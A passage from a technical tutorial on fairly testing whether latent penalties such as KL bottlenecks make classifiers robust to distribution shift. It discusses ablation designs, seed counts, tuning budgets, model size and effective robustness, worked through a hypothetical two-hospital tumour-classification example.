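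If the ball had stayed at 0 and a reflection had produced the same camera readings, 0.73 would have been the better estimate. The latent is identical in both cases, so its stability can't show whether the ball moved or a reflection changed the readings. Comparing the readings with the predictions at least shows that something is wrong. At the settled estimate, the model predicts 0.36 and the camera reads 4, a gap of about 3.6 standard deviations at every step.

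This calculation fixes the weights by hand, while a trained network can learn to give the camera more weight when a reading is unusual. Still, Huang's experiment hints that an additional prior can make the signal harder to recover. BJEPA, a second version of the model, combines each prediction with such a prior when it runs. It recovered the signal less well than VJEPA at all three levels of distraction in the table, scoring 0.981, 0.899 and 0.841.

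Testing a world model for this fault requires both harmless changes, such as new lighting with the objects left in place, and real changes, such as moved objects under the original lighting.

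## Building a fair comparison

Few of the experiments above show which part of a latent penalty made the difference, because most of them changed more than one of the noise, penalty, tuning and architecture at once. Hospital A can separate these effects by training several versions of one network on the same slides, with the same encoder and number of latent coordinates. In the next section, model size also varies.

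### Six control models

| Model | What training adds | What the head receives at Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing | z |
| Tuned | Weight decay and augmentation | z |
| Length penalty | The same, plus (β/2)‖z‖² | z |
| Noise only | Weight decay and augmentation, plus fixed-size noise on bounded latents | z without noise |
| Full, sampled | Weight decay and augmentation, plus learned noise and the KL penalty | μ + σε |
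| Full, mean | Nothing further: this is the "full, sampled" network again | μ |

Weight decay penalises large weights, and augmentation trains the network on randomly altered copies of each slide. Every trained model except the plain one needs its own search over these settings, because the best values may change once the latent has its own penalty.

The length-penalty model also needs weight decay. Without it, the head can make up for smaller latents with larger weights, and the penalty does little more than set the scale of the latents.

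The noise-only model needs a bound on its latents, like the one in *Probabilistic Precipitation Nowcasting with Rectified Flow Transformers*, so that the encoder can't make the noise negligible by scaling up its latents. If the noise-only model beats the tuned one, testing a version with the bound but no noise will show whether the bound or the noise helped.

### What each difference identifies

| Comparison | What the difference identifies |
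|---|---|
| Tuned against plain | Ordinary regularisation and augmentation |
| Length penalty against tuned | Pulling the latents towards zero |
| Noise only against tuned | Training on noisy, bounded latents |
| Full, mean against tuned | The whole effect of latent regularisation on a model that runs without noise |
| Full, mean against length penalty | Noise, and the encoder's freedom to set its size |
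| Full, mean against noise only | The KL penalty, together with learned noise in place of fixed noise and a bound |
| Full, sampled against full, mean | Sampling at deployment, since the weights are identical |

The most important comparison for Hospital B is between the full encoder, using its mean as the representation, and the tuned deterministic encoder. Comparing the full encoder with the plain one would credit the latent penalty with any improvement that weight decay and augmentation could have achieved.

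These differences need not add up, because noise and a length penalty may help only in combination. To test this, Hospital A can complete a two-by-two grid by training an encoder with a fixed σ, for which the KL penalty reduces to a length penalty. All four models need the same bound on their latents. Here are some invented accuracies at Hospital B:

| | No noise | Fixed noise |
|---|---|---|
| No length penalty | 78% | 79% |
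| Length penalty | 78% | 82% |

The penalty alone adds nothing and the noise alone adds 1 point, but together they add 4, so 3 of the 4 points appear only when both are used.

A gain in accuracy may still come from the head rather than the encoder. To check, one can discard every head, fit new ones in the same way to each encoder's noiseless latents from Hospital A's slides, and test them unchanged at Hospital B. If the full encoder's advantage disappears, training with noise had improved the old head. Normalised drift is a second check that does not involve a head.

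### Replacing the sampling with explicit penalties

Ghosh and colleagues trained most of this series as autoencoders with the same architecture. They scored image generation by the Fréchet distance between the features of generated and real images, where lower is better. For each model below, they generated images by fitting a mixture of ten Gaussians to the latents after training and decoding samples from it.

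| Autoencoder | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10.66 | 76.47 | 45.10 |
| Length penalty | 9.81 | 76.28 | 44.68 |
| Length penalty, weight decay on the decoder | 8.69 | 74.16 | 47.97 |
| Length penalty, limited decoder slopes | 11.74 | 75.30 | 40.95 |
| Length penalty with fixed noise | 17.87 | 86.64 | 49.30 |
| Standard variational autoencoder | 17.66 | 103.78 | 45.52 |

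In each column, a deterministic model with explicit penalties scores best, so such penalties can replace sampling when the aim is generation quality. This experiment did not measure stability under shift.

The plain autoencoder also did well, but only with the ten-Gaussian mixture. With a single Gaussian, its score on digits worsened from 10.66 to 58.73, a larger difference than between any two rows of the table. This choice, made after training, can matter more than the regulariser, so Hospital A should fit and calibrate every head the same way.

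Another model had weight decay on the decoder but no length penalty. With a single Gaussian, it scored 315 on digits, compared with 22 when the penalty was included. The encoder could probably spread out its latents to make up for the decoder's small weights, which is the scaling problem again.

The precipitation study compared three treatments of the latent when forecasting rain from radar. Its main error score was 0.0222 without regularisation, 0.0201 with a KL penalty and 0.0196 with bounded, noisy latents. The ranking reversed on a score for predicting where rain would fall, where higher is better, with 0.514 for no regularisation, 0.499 for the KL penalty and 0.492 for bounded, noisy latents. So noise without a KL penalty can match or beat the penalty on one measure and do worse on another. This experiment didn't test shift either, and it can't separate the effects of the bound and the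 noise because they were applied together.

### Checking that the latent carries information

Before comparing robustness, one should check whether the full encoder has partly or wholly collapsed. The obvious first measure is the KL penalty for each coordinate, averaged over slides. A second is the number of active units. *On the Necessity and Effectiveness of Learning the Prior of Variational Auto-Encoder* (2019) counts a coordinate as active if the variance of its mean across the data exceeds 0.01. The two measures can disagree, as these four invented coordinates show.

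| Coordinate | Average KL (nats) | Variance of μ | What it carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 0, σ = 1 for every slide | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| μ = 1, σ = 1 for every slide | 0.5 | 0 | Nothing, despite the positive KL |
| μ varies slightly, σ = 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | At most 0.01 nats, despite counting as active |
| μ varies widely, σ = 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.99 | Up to 2.3 nats |

The threshold of 0.01 assumes a prior with variance 1, so it has no meaning for a deterministic encoder, whose scale is arbitrary.

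Having some unused coordinates is normal. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018) describes how some coordinates are typically precise while the rest are almost pure noise that the decoder ignores. *Entropy-Based Characterisation of the Polarised Regime in Latent Variable Models* (2026) discusses a mixed type of coordinate, whose σ² is near 0 for some inputs and near 1 for others. Such a coordinate might be precise for tumour slides and noise for healthy ones. Averaging σ² over all slides would hide this, so it's worth plotting the distribution as well.

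The most direct way to check whether the head uses the latent z is to replace z and see whether the error rises. The replacement can be the prior mean (zero), random noise from the prior, or the latent of a different slide. If none of these makes the predictions worse, the head isn't using z. When the penalty is weak, the latent of a different slide is the fairest replacement, because zero may be far from any latent the head was trained on.

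The tumour classifier's head receives only the latent, so if the latent collapses, accuracy falls to chance. But some models give the later network another view of the input. These models can perform well even with a collapsed latent, so accuracy alone won't reveal the collapse.

### A robot-policy ablation that didn't reproduce

Action Chunking Transformers (ACT), a popular method for teaching robots from demonstrations, is a model of this kind. During training, an encoder takes the robot's joint positions and the next 100 actions of a demonstration, and outputs a Gaussian over a 32-dimensional latent z. A decoder learns to reproduce those actions from the camera images, the joint positions and a sample of z. The latent is meant to capture differences in style between demonstrations. When the robot acts on its own, the future actions don't exist yet, so the policy sets z to zero.

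The original ACT paper reported that removing the latent encoder cut the mean success rate from 35.3% to 2% on two simulated tasks, handing over a cube and inserting a peg. It didn't give the training length, the number of seeds or the uncertainty for this ablation. In *The Latent That Never Was*, Kang (2026) reran the ablation in the original code.

The first attempt gave the opposite result. Over three seeds and 10,000 training steps, the policies succeeded 26.0% of the time with the latent encoder and 45.2% without it. These runs used images that had been through lossy video compression. When Kang switched to the original images and extended the test to ten seeds, the success rate was 3.3 points higher with the encoder (95% interval −7.0 to +13.6). In three longer runs of 100,000 steps, it was 3.9 points higher (−3.7 to +11.5). The drop to 2% never appeared, and Kang couldn't find its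 cause. A modest effect in either direction remains possible.

The latent carried almost no information. At the default penalty weight of β = 10, each nat adds 10 to the loss. The reconstruction error is only about 0.09, so removing it completely would offset the penalty on just 0.009 nats. In Kang's version of the code, no coordinate was active at the default weight. In six runs of the original code, replacing the sampled latent with zero, or with the latent from another stretch of actions, changed the validation error by less than 1%.

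The KL penalty can't be the whole explanation, because lowering β to 0.001 didn't help. At that weight, each nat of KL adds a penalty of only about 1% of the reconstruction error, yet the average KL was still about 0.0021 nats. Kang leaves the cause open, and the candidates include the encoder's learning speed and the sampling noise.

Kang also ran a noise control, which replaced the encoder's output with standard normal noise during training and with zero afterwards, as usual. On the cube task, the success rates were 74.4% with the encoder, 74.0% with noise and 74.2% with neither. These differences are much smaller than the variation between the three seeds, so there's no sign that either the encoder's information or the noise affected the policy.

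A null result like this is convincing only if the measurements can detect a useful latent. The replacement test did detect one in two other settings. On a different task, pushing an object across a table, two of the 32 coordinates were active at β = 0.01, and the latent cut the reconstruction error by 14.4%. On the cube task with no penalty, it cut the error by 84%. Counting active units was less reliable, because when Kang exempted a small amount of KL per coordinate from the penalty, up to all 32 coordinates became active but the reconstructions were no better.

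Better reconstruction didn't guarantee better behaviour either. Kang generated demonstrations in which a coin flip decided between a high and a low handover. With β = 0.00001, the latent cut the error early in the movement by more than 75%, but the policies succeeded less often than those without the encoder. The policies with the encoder had trained with a useful latent but then had to act with z = 0.

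Kang trained and tested the policies on the same simulated tasks, so this tests an ablation, not deployment shift. It is still a reason for caution about any large reported benefit from a probabilistic encoder when the report includes no seeds or check on the latent.

### Choosing β and checkpoints

Kang's experiments also show that the choice of checkpoint can reverse the result. On the cube task, the final policies, after 100,000 steps, did 4.4 points better with the encoder than without it. At the checkpoints with the lowest validation loss in the same runs, policies with the encoder did 4.1 points worse than those without. The original code adds the KL penalty to that loss only for policies with an encoder, so the two kinds of policy were selected by different criteria. Hospital A should use one criterion for all its models, such as prediction loss on held-out slides with the noise turned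 off.

It should also make these choices without looking at Hospital B's slides. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) shows how much difference this makes. The paper introduces DomainBed, a benchmark for methods that train on data from several sources and are tested on a new one, and compares three ways of choosing settings. The table gives percentage accuracy on coloured digits for ordinary training and for a method that penalises violations of the invariance condition described earlier.

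| How to choose the settings | Ordinary training | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training sources | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave out each training source in turn | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Held-out data from the test source | 58.5 | 70.2 |

The invariance penalty appears to gain almost 12 points, but only if researchers choose its settings on data from the test source. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this oracle selection and don't accept it as valid benchmarking. Researchers who report such results should label them as oracle selection and limit how many times they use test-source data for each method.

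If Hospital A has enough scanners, leaving out one at a time is a reasonable way to choose β, because it favours values that work on an unfamiliar machine. In DomainBed, this rule did worse than ordinary validation. Ordinary training averaged 63.8% with it and 67.0% with ordinary validation, but most of that gap comes from the coloured digits. Over the other six datasets, the gap is about 0.8 points. With only one scanner, Hospital A has to rely on ordinary validation, which favours whatever β gives the best accuracy at Hospital A.

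Researchers still disagree about oracle selection. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) uses it. *Moment Alignment* (2025) reports results under both oracle and ordinary selection but argues that the oracle is more realistic, since few people would deploy a model without checking it on some target data. That describes practice fairly, but a method that needs labelled slides from Hospital B loses the main advantage of latent regularisation. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) treats the gap between oracle and ordinary selection as a measure of leaked test information, and finds that testing each model on several new sources reduces this leakage.

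No rule that selects a checkpoint using only Hospital A's data can be right for every possible shift. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. Suppose two checkpoints disagree about a single slide. There could be one hospital where every slide looks like that one and the first checkpoint is right, and another where the slides look the same but the second is right. Hospital A's data are the same in both cases, so no rule can pick the better checkpoint in both.

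Liu and colleagues also found that calibration alone is a dangerous criterion for choosing a checkpoint. On photographs of office objects, the checkpoint with the lowest calibration error was the untrained network in 94.4% of runs, with an accuracy of 2.55% on the new source. Choosing β by drift alone has the same flaw, because a collapsed encoder has no drift.

Their remedy is to keep only the checkpoints within half a point of the best validation accuracy, then choose the one whose predicted probabilities are best. Over 360 runs, this slightly improved calibration on the new source and changed accuracy by +0.21 points (95% interval −0.06 to +0.50). In a larger set of 540 runs, however, 76 lost at least a point of accuracy. A similar rule for β, which nobody seems to have tested, would keep the values within half a point of the best accuracy at Hospital A and choose the one with the lowest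 normalised drift between Hospital A's scanners.

### Equal tuning budgets

The full probabilistic encoder has extra settings, including β and latent size, so it's easy to try more versions of it. This alone can produce an apparent gain. Suppose the validation accuracies of randomly chosen settings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the best of 20 will score 1.87 points above the mean and the best of 5 only 1.16, so the model with the larger search would lead by 0.7 points even if the two methods were identical.

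DomainBed gives every method 20 random settings for each test source. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, so their error bars include variation from the random search. This required training 45,900 networks. Under each of the three selection rules, no method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. With settings chosen on the training sources, ordinary training scored 67.0% and the best of the other eight methods scored 67.2%.

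Ordinary training also beat the best published results for more elaborate methods on four datasets, scoring 67.5% against 65.5% on the office objects, for example. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect this was due to a larger network, strong augmentation, careful tuning and, on one dataset, more training data. DomainBed shows how much of an apparent gain can come from a weak baseline, but it doesn't settle the question about latent regularisation because none of its nine methods uses a KL penalty to a prior.

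Augmentation needs particular care in the tumour example. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz think of it as removing features, since a network trained on randomly recoloured slides learns to rely less on colour. If only the penalised encoder had colour augmentation, any gain on a new scanner could come from the augmentation rather than the penalty.

Search budgets have varied since. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) keeps the 20 settings, with three seeds for each, and selects on the training sources only. *Moment Alignment* cut the search to five settings because of limited time and computing power. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) retunes every component that a comparison doesn't hold fixed. That is the right approach for the six models here, because a weight decay that suits the plain encoder may be too strong once the KL penalty also regularises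 the latent.

### How many seeds

After tuning, Hospital A should retrain each chosen model with new random seeds. A paired design uses the same seed for both models in a comparison, so that they share a data split, a slide order and, where possible, starting weights. The result for each seed is the difference between the two models' accuracies at Hospital B.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a pilot of around ten seeds to estimate the standard deviation s of these differences, and a decision about the smallest gain Δ that would matter. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a true gain, the standard formula is

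n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/Δ)².

With s = 3 points and Δ = 2 points, n = 7.84 × 2.25 = 17.6, which rounds up to 18 pairs. The formula treats s as known, but s is an estimate, and using the t distribution to account for that raises the number to 20.

| True gain, with s = 3 points | Pairs by the formula | Pairs with the t distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 71 | 73 |
| 2 points | 18 | 20 |
| 3 points | 8 | 10 |

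Training all six models with twenty seeds each takes 100 runs, because the two versions of the full encoder share weights. If that is too many, training only the tuned and full models takes 40.

A comparison with three seeds, a common choice, can detect only large effects. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) calculates that with three pairs and a standard deviation of 3.4 points, a one-sided test has an 80% chance of detecting a true gain only if the gain is at least 7.8 points. Correcting for six separate tests raises this to 19.3 points, so Hospital A should name its main comparison in advance. *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026) states that its three-seed results can rule out a large effect but not a small one.

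The standard deviation may also be far more than 3 points. Kang's ten-seed interval implies about 14 points, and detecting a 2-point gain would then take around 400 pairs. The bottleneck classifiers that Korshunova and colleagues tested under attack also varied widely between seeds, so a pilot is worth running.

Pairing helps only if a seed that is lucky for one model tends to be lucky for the other. If both models' accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the difference is

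s² = 9 + 9 − 18ρ.

A correlation of 0.5 gives s = 3, as in the example. With no correlation, s is 4.2 and the formula gives 36 pairs instead of 18. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) warns that the benefit may be small when two methods use their seeds for different random processes. This could easily happen here because a probabilistic encoder draws latent noise at every step and a deterministic one doesn't. If each encoder draws all its random numbers from one stream, their augmentations and slide order will soon differ. Giving the latent noise its own stream avoids this.

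Hospital A also needs a rule for collapsed runs. It would never deploy a classifier that performs at chance on its own slides, so it can reasonably exclude such runs if it applies the same test to every model, uses only its own data and reports how many it excluded. Excluding runs because they fail at Hospital B would hide the instability that the comparison is meant to measure.

Extra seeds reduce the uncertainty from training, but not the uncertainty from having few test cases. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares two kinds of network on 64 test maps. Measuring the gap between them to within 5 points takes 21 seeds for a claim about only those maps, and 178 for a claim that also covers new maps. For one of the networks alone, no number of seeds would be enough. Similarly, twenty seeds tested on slides from Hospital B can give a precise answer about Hospital B, but a claim about new hospitals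 needs slides from several hospitals.

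## Separating the penalty from model size

A larger network usually makes fewer mistakes on shifted images, with or without a latent penalty. In *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, replacing a plain 50-layer ResNet (a standard type of image network) with a plain 152-layer one cut the error from 94.2% to 87.1% on ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong. Adding a bottleneck to a network of fixed size never improved the error by more than 3 points. If Hospital A compares a large probabilistic encoder with a small deterministic one, the difference in size alone could determine which does better.

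### How size gets into the comparison

A probabilistic encoder often has more weights than its deterministic counterpart. If the last layer turns 2,048 features into 256 means, it has about 524,000 weights, and a second layer for the standard deviations adds as many again. Hospital B doesn't need the second layer if it uses only the means, but the layer is still used in training. An autoencoder also needs a decoder, and the nuisance-extended bottleneck of Jeong, Yu and colleagues needs several extra networks.

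The conditional entropy bottleneck's penalty is easier to separate from model size, because the simple version that Fischer and Alemi use adds only the class means. The usual head doesn't use these after training, so the deployed network is the same size as the plain one.

Models with the same number of parameters can still differ in other ways, because the best penalty coefficient may depend on model size. A coefficient tuned on a small network can be too weak for a large one, which makes the penalty look less useful at scale. Large models also tend to be trained on more varied data, and it is easy to mistake the benefit of that data for a benefit of the architecture.

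### Crossing size with the penalty

The remedy is to train every size both with and without the penalty. Here are some invented accuracies at Hospital B:

| | Penalty off | Penalty on | Gain from the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 76% | 79% | 3 points |
| Large network | 82% | 83% | 1 point |
| Gain from size | 6 points | 4 points | |

The large penalised network gains 7 points over the small plain one. Across the full table, the penalty adds an average of 2 points and the larger size adds an average of 5. The two effects interact, with the penalty adding 2 points less in the large network than in the small one.

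Model size includes width, depth and latent dimension, which should be varied separately. Doubling the width of every layer normally doubles the latent dimension too, and this changes the effect of a given β because the KL penalty is summed over latent coordinates. A fixed-size layer between the encoder and the latent lets Hospital A vary encoder width and latent dimension independently. Two widths, two depths and two latent dimensions give eight networks. Training each with the penalty off and at three strengths takes 32 runs before any repeats.

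All 32 networks should use the same slides and the same amount of computing. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the work per slide, so with the same computing, the wider network trains on each slide about a quarter as often and may end up undertrained. Retraining the widest networks with the full number of passes would show whether this happened. Hospital A should retune β and weight decay at each size.

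An interaction takes many more runs to detect than an average effect. Suppose the paired difference between penalised and plain networks has a standard deviation of 3 points, as in the earlier example. By the same formula, 9 pairs at each of two sizes are enough to detect an average penalty effect of 2 points, but 36 pairs at each size are needed to detect a 2-point difference between the effects at the two sizes.

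### The 86 ImageNet networks

Fischer and Alemi came close to this design. They trained 6 plain networks and 80 with a bottleneck, using ten penalty strengths for each kind of bottleneck network. They trained four architectures with AutoAugment, and also trained the two normal-width ones without it. For each kind of bottleneck network, they give detailed results for the penalty strength with the best accuracy on clean images.

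The table gives error rates in percent for the networks with AutoAugment. Each arrow goes from the plain network's error rate to that of the same network with a bottleneck. "Corrupted" is the average over 15 corruptions at five severities.

| Network | Clean | Corrupted | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 22.5 → 21.9 | 50.8 → 49.0 | 94.2 → 92.0 |
| ResNet-50, double width | 21.8 → 20.2 | 48.9 → 45.5 | 89.8 → 88.1 |
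| ResNet-152 | 20.7 → 19.9 | 45.2 → 43.3 | 87.1 → 86.5 |
| ResNet-152, double width | 20.7 → 19.3 | 45.5 → 41.8 | 84.6 → 82.0 |

Averaging each change over the other two gives its separate effect, in points of error removed.

| Change | Clean | Corrupted | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the bottleneck | 1.1 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Doubling the width | 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| ResNet-152 instead of ResNet-50 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 6.0 |

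Depth mattered most on all three tests. The bottleneck helped more than doubling the width on clean and corrupted images, but less than half as much on ImageNet-A. A double-width ResNet-50 with a bottleneck did about as well as a plain ResNet-152, with slightly fewer errors on clean images and slightly more on the other two tests.

The bottleneck had a small but consistent advantage over plain networks. Across the six combinations of architecture and augmentation, it lowered the error in 89 of the 90 comparisons on single corruptions. The exception was contrast in ResNet-152, where the error rose by 0.1 points. These comparisons aren't independent, since six plain networks supply all 90 baselines, but they are still better evidence for a latent penalty than the CIFAR results described earlier.

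On corrupted images, augmentation had a much larger effect than either the bottleneck or model size. AutoAugment cut a plain ResNet-50's corrupted error from 60.9% to 50.8%. It also reduced the bottleneck's gain on corrupted images from 4.0 points to 1.8 in ResNet-50 and from 4.9 to 1.9 in ResNet-152, so augmentation could also achieve more than half of that gain. On clean images and ImageNet-A, AutoAugment helped a plain ResNet-50 less than moving to ResNet-152 did.

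### Do the gains grow with size?

Fischer and Alemi argue that they do. They cite clean-accuracy gains of 1.2 points for the normal-width networks and 1.6 and 1.8 points for the double-width ones. But in this comparison, only the double-width networks were trained with AutoAugment, and they also used a different head, which classifies by the learned class means. The paper's results also show a gain of 0.8 points for ResNet-152, not the 1.2 given in the text.

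With AutoAugment and the ordinary head throughout, the gain in accuracy grew with width but was almost the same with 50 layers as with 152. On clean images, the gain at normal width was 0.6 points with 50 layers and 0.8 with 152, compared with 1.6 and 1.4 at double width. On corrupted images, it was 1.8 and 1.9 points at normal width and 3.4 and 3.7 at double width.

ImageNet-A shows no clear pattern. The bottleneck's gains were 2.2 and 0.6 points at normal width and 1.7 and 2.6 at double width, and 0.6 points is only 45 photographs. The comparison across model sizes also depends on whether gains are measured in points or proportionally. The bottleneck raised the number of correct answers by 38% in the smallest network but by 17% in the largest.

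The growth with width may also reflect a weak baseline. Doubling the width of the plain ResNet-152 left its clean error at 20.7% and slightly raised its corrupted error. Fischer and Alemi suggest that this network was overfitting. They used the same weight decay for all the networks, so the bottleneck may have provided regularisation that the wide networks lacked. A stronger weight decay might have had the same effect.

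The bottleneck networks also had a tuning advantage, because they were tried with ten settings and the plain networks with only one. With a standard deviation of 0.1 points between runs, picking the best of ten would by itself add about 0.15 points. That can't explain a gain of 1.6 points, but it could be a noticeable part of a gain of 0.6.

### Larger networks can train under stronger compression

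The best penalty strength changed with size. Recall that the penalty weight in this method is e^(−ρ), so a lower ρ means stronger compression.

| Network, with AutoAugment | Best ρ | Penalty weight |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6 | 0.0025 |
| ResNet-50, double width | 3 | 0.050 |
| ResNet-152 | 3 | 0.050 |
| ResNet-152, double width | 2 | 0.135 |

The best penalty weight was 55 times larger for the largest network than for the smallest. Part of this trend arises because Fischer and Alemi chose the most compressed setting when results were nearly tied. In ResNet-152, five settings were within 0.1 points of each other, and they chose ρ = 3 over values from 5 to 8. Still, using one penalty weight for every size would have put some of the networks at a disadvantage.

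Fischer shows that, in theory, if every image has one definite label, a sufficiently powerful model at ρ = 0 should keep exactly the information the label requires. But Fischer and Alemi found on every dataset they tried that networks with too little capacity collapsed to chance under strong compression, and that training at low ρ became possible only with more capacity.

The Gaussian bottleneck suggests how the effect of β could depend on model size. In this model, the encoder keeps a feature only if β is below the square of the feature's correlation with the target. Suppose a small network can compute only a crude feature with a correlation of 0.6, while a large one finds a better feature with a correlation of 0.9. The thresholds are then 0.36 and 0.81, so at β = 0.5 the small network discards its only useful feature, while the large one keeps the better feature.

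Collapsed runs can distort a comparison that pools different sizes. In this invented example, the small network fails under the strong penalty.

| | Off | Weak penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 76% | 78% | Collapsed |
| Large network | 82% | 83% | 83% |
| Average of the runs that trained | 79% | 80.5% | 83% |

Strengthening the penalty did not improve the large network and made training fail in the small one, even though the bottom row appears to show a 2.5-point gain. Hospital A should compare penalty strengths within each model size and report where training failed.

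### Accuracy beyond what clean accuracy predicts

Varying model size and the penalty independently shows how much each contributes, but not whether the penalty makes a network more stable or just more accurate everywhere. Mean corruption error doesn't distinguish between these two effects either.

To separate the two, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, plot ordinary accuracy against shifted accuracy for many standard models and fit a line. Then

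effective robustness = accuracy under shift − accuracy the line predicts.

Suppose the line predicts that a model scoring 80% on ordinary images will score 70% under shift. If the model actually scores 75% under shift, its effective robustness is 5 percentage points. A model on the line has zero effective robustness, however accurate it is.

A method can have positive effective robustness and still lower accuracy under shift. Networks trained to resist attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on slightly different frames of the same video, but among the ResNet-50 models, this training lowered accuracy on those frames by an average of 8.5 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the change in shifted accuracy when a method is applied to a given model. A useful method should increase both effective and relative robustness.

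"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Most methods designed for robustness gave little or no effective robustness on natural shifts, such as a freshly collected test set. Effective robustness on artificial corruptions correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on that test set, so a real gain on blur and noise may not carry over to a new source of images.

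*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found similar lines for many other datasets, using more than 3,000 models. On a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, regularisation or training length moved it along the line but not off it. A latent penalty is a form of regularisation, so it is reasonable to expect the same effect from it by default.

### Why regularisation can leave a model on the line

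Miller and colleagues explain the lines with a simple model. The two classes are Gaussian clouds centred at μ and −μ, with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights w has accuracy

accuracy before the shift = Φ(w·μ / (σ‖w‖)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The shift multiplies the distance between the classes by a, multiplies the spread by g, and also moves the centres in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given w, so the classifier hardly notices that movement. This leaves

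Φ⁻¹(accuracy after) ≈ (a/g) Φ⁻¹(accuracy before).

With a/g = 0.7, a classifier that scores 90% before the shift scores about 81.5% after it, and one that scores 95% drops to 87.5%. The same relation holds for every w that doesn't depend on the direction of the shift. Regularisation changes w, so it can raise or lower accuracy, but the accuracies before and after the shift still satisfy the formula.

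Regularisation can move a model off the line if the noise changes shape. Suppose one feature has means of ±1 and a variance of 1, and another has means of ±0.1 and a variance of 0.01. The two features are equally informative, so the best classifier gives the small one ten times the weight. Deployment then adds noise with variance 0.25 to both. A ridge penalty, which penalises squared weights, helps a lot here.

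| Linear classifier | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 92% | 65% |
| Ridge penalty of 0.25 | 85% | 82% |
| KL penalty with fixed noise | 92% | 65% |

The KL penalty does not change the classifier's predictions because it shrinks both weights by the same factor, as in the earlier linear example, and the classifier uses only the sign of its score. Miller and colleagues also find ridge regularisation effective in this setting, and their CIFAR-10 experiment supports the explanation. Plain Gaussian noise gave a poor linear fit (R² = 0.44), but noise with the same covariance as the photographs gave a good one (R² = 0.93).

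### How much of the bottleneck's gain is clean accuracy

The plain networks in the ImageNet study give a rough baseline. Without AutoAugment, going from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 cut clean error by 1.6 points and corrupted error by 4.1, or about 2.6 points for each point of clean error. The bottleneck cut ResNet-50's clean error by 1.2 points. At the same rate, this predicts a cut in corrupted error of

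1.2 × 4.1/1.6 = 3.1 points.

The actual cut was 4.0 points, so better clean accuracy could account for about three-quarters of it.

A line fitted to the four plain networks trained with AutoAugment has corrupted error falling 3.1 points and ImageNet-A error falling 4.5 points for each point that clean error falls. The table compares the gains predicted from these rates with the ones Fischer and Alemi measured.

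| Network | Clean gain | Corrupted: predicted | Corrupted: actual | ImageNet-A: predicted | ImageNet-A: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no AutoAugment | 1.2 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| ResNet-152, no AutoAugment | 0.8 | 2.1 | 4.9 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| ResNet-50, double width | 1.6 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 7.1 | 1.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
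| ResNet-152, double width | 1.4 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 2.6 |

With AutoAugment, the bottleneck never did better than its gain on clean images predicted. For the double-width ResNet-50 with the class-mean head, the 1.8-point clean gain that Fischer and Alemi cite predicts a 5.5-point cut in corrupted error, but the actual cut was 3.3 points. Without AutoAugment, the bottleneck did better than predicted on corrupted images, clearly so in ResNet-152.

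These baselines are crude. One line is fitted to two networks and the other to four, with no repeated runs. Three of the four bottleneck networks with AutoAugment were more accurate on clean images than any plain network, so the predictions for them extrapolate beyond the data used to fit the line. Taori and colleagues fit their lines after a logit transformation and use far more models.

ImageNet-A is a particularly awkward test for this purpose. It contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so models less accurate than that network score close to chance, and more accurate ones improve very quickly. Taori and colleagues found that each extra point on ordinary images brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. They measured ordinary accuracy on the 200 classes the two sets share, so their rate isn't directly comparable with the 4.5 above. At either rate, a small gain in general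 accuracy can look like a large gain in robustness.

Matching models on clean accuracy avoids the need for a line. In their calibration tests, Fischer and Alemi did this by choosing the bottleneck network whose clean accuracy was closest to the plain network's. In four of six cases this meant stronger compression than before. The bottleneck networks were still more accurate on average at all five levels of corruption, and better calibrated. They were also more accurate on clean images, so the match wasn't exact, but the result suggests that choosing the penalty for clean accuracy understates how much it can improve robustness.

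*The Supervised Information Bottleneck* (2025) cites the ImageNet study as further evidence that the method improves accuracy and robustness. The evidence for accuracy is stronger, and it may be enough for a hospital that only wants fewer mistakes.

### When there is no line

Hospital B can't rely on this correction. One of the datasets Miller and colleagues examined, Camelyon17-WILDS, is almost exactly the tumour example. A classifier learns to detect tumours in tissue from some hospitals and is tested on tissue from another, with different staining and imaging. They found no clear linear relationship between accuracy on the familiar hospitals and accuracy on the new one. Models that scored 95% on the former scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the latter.

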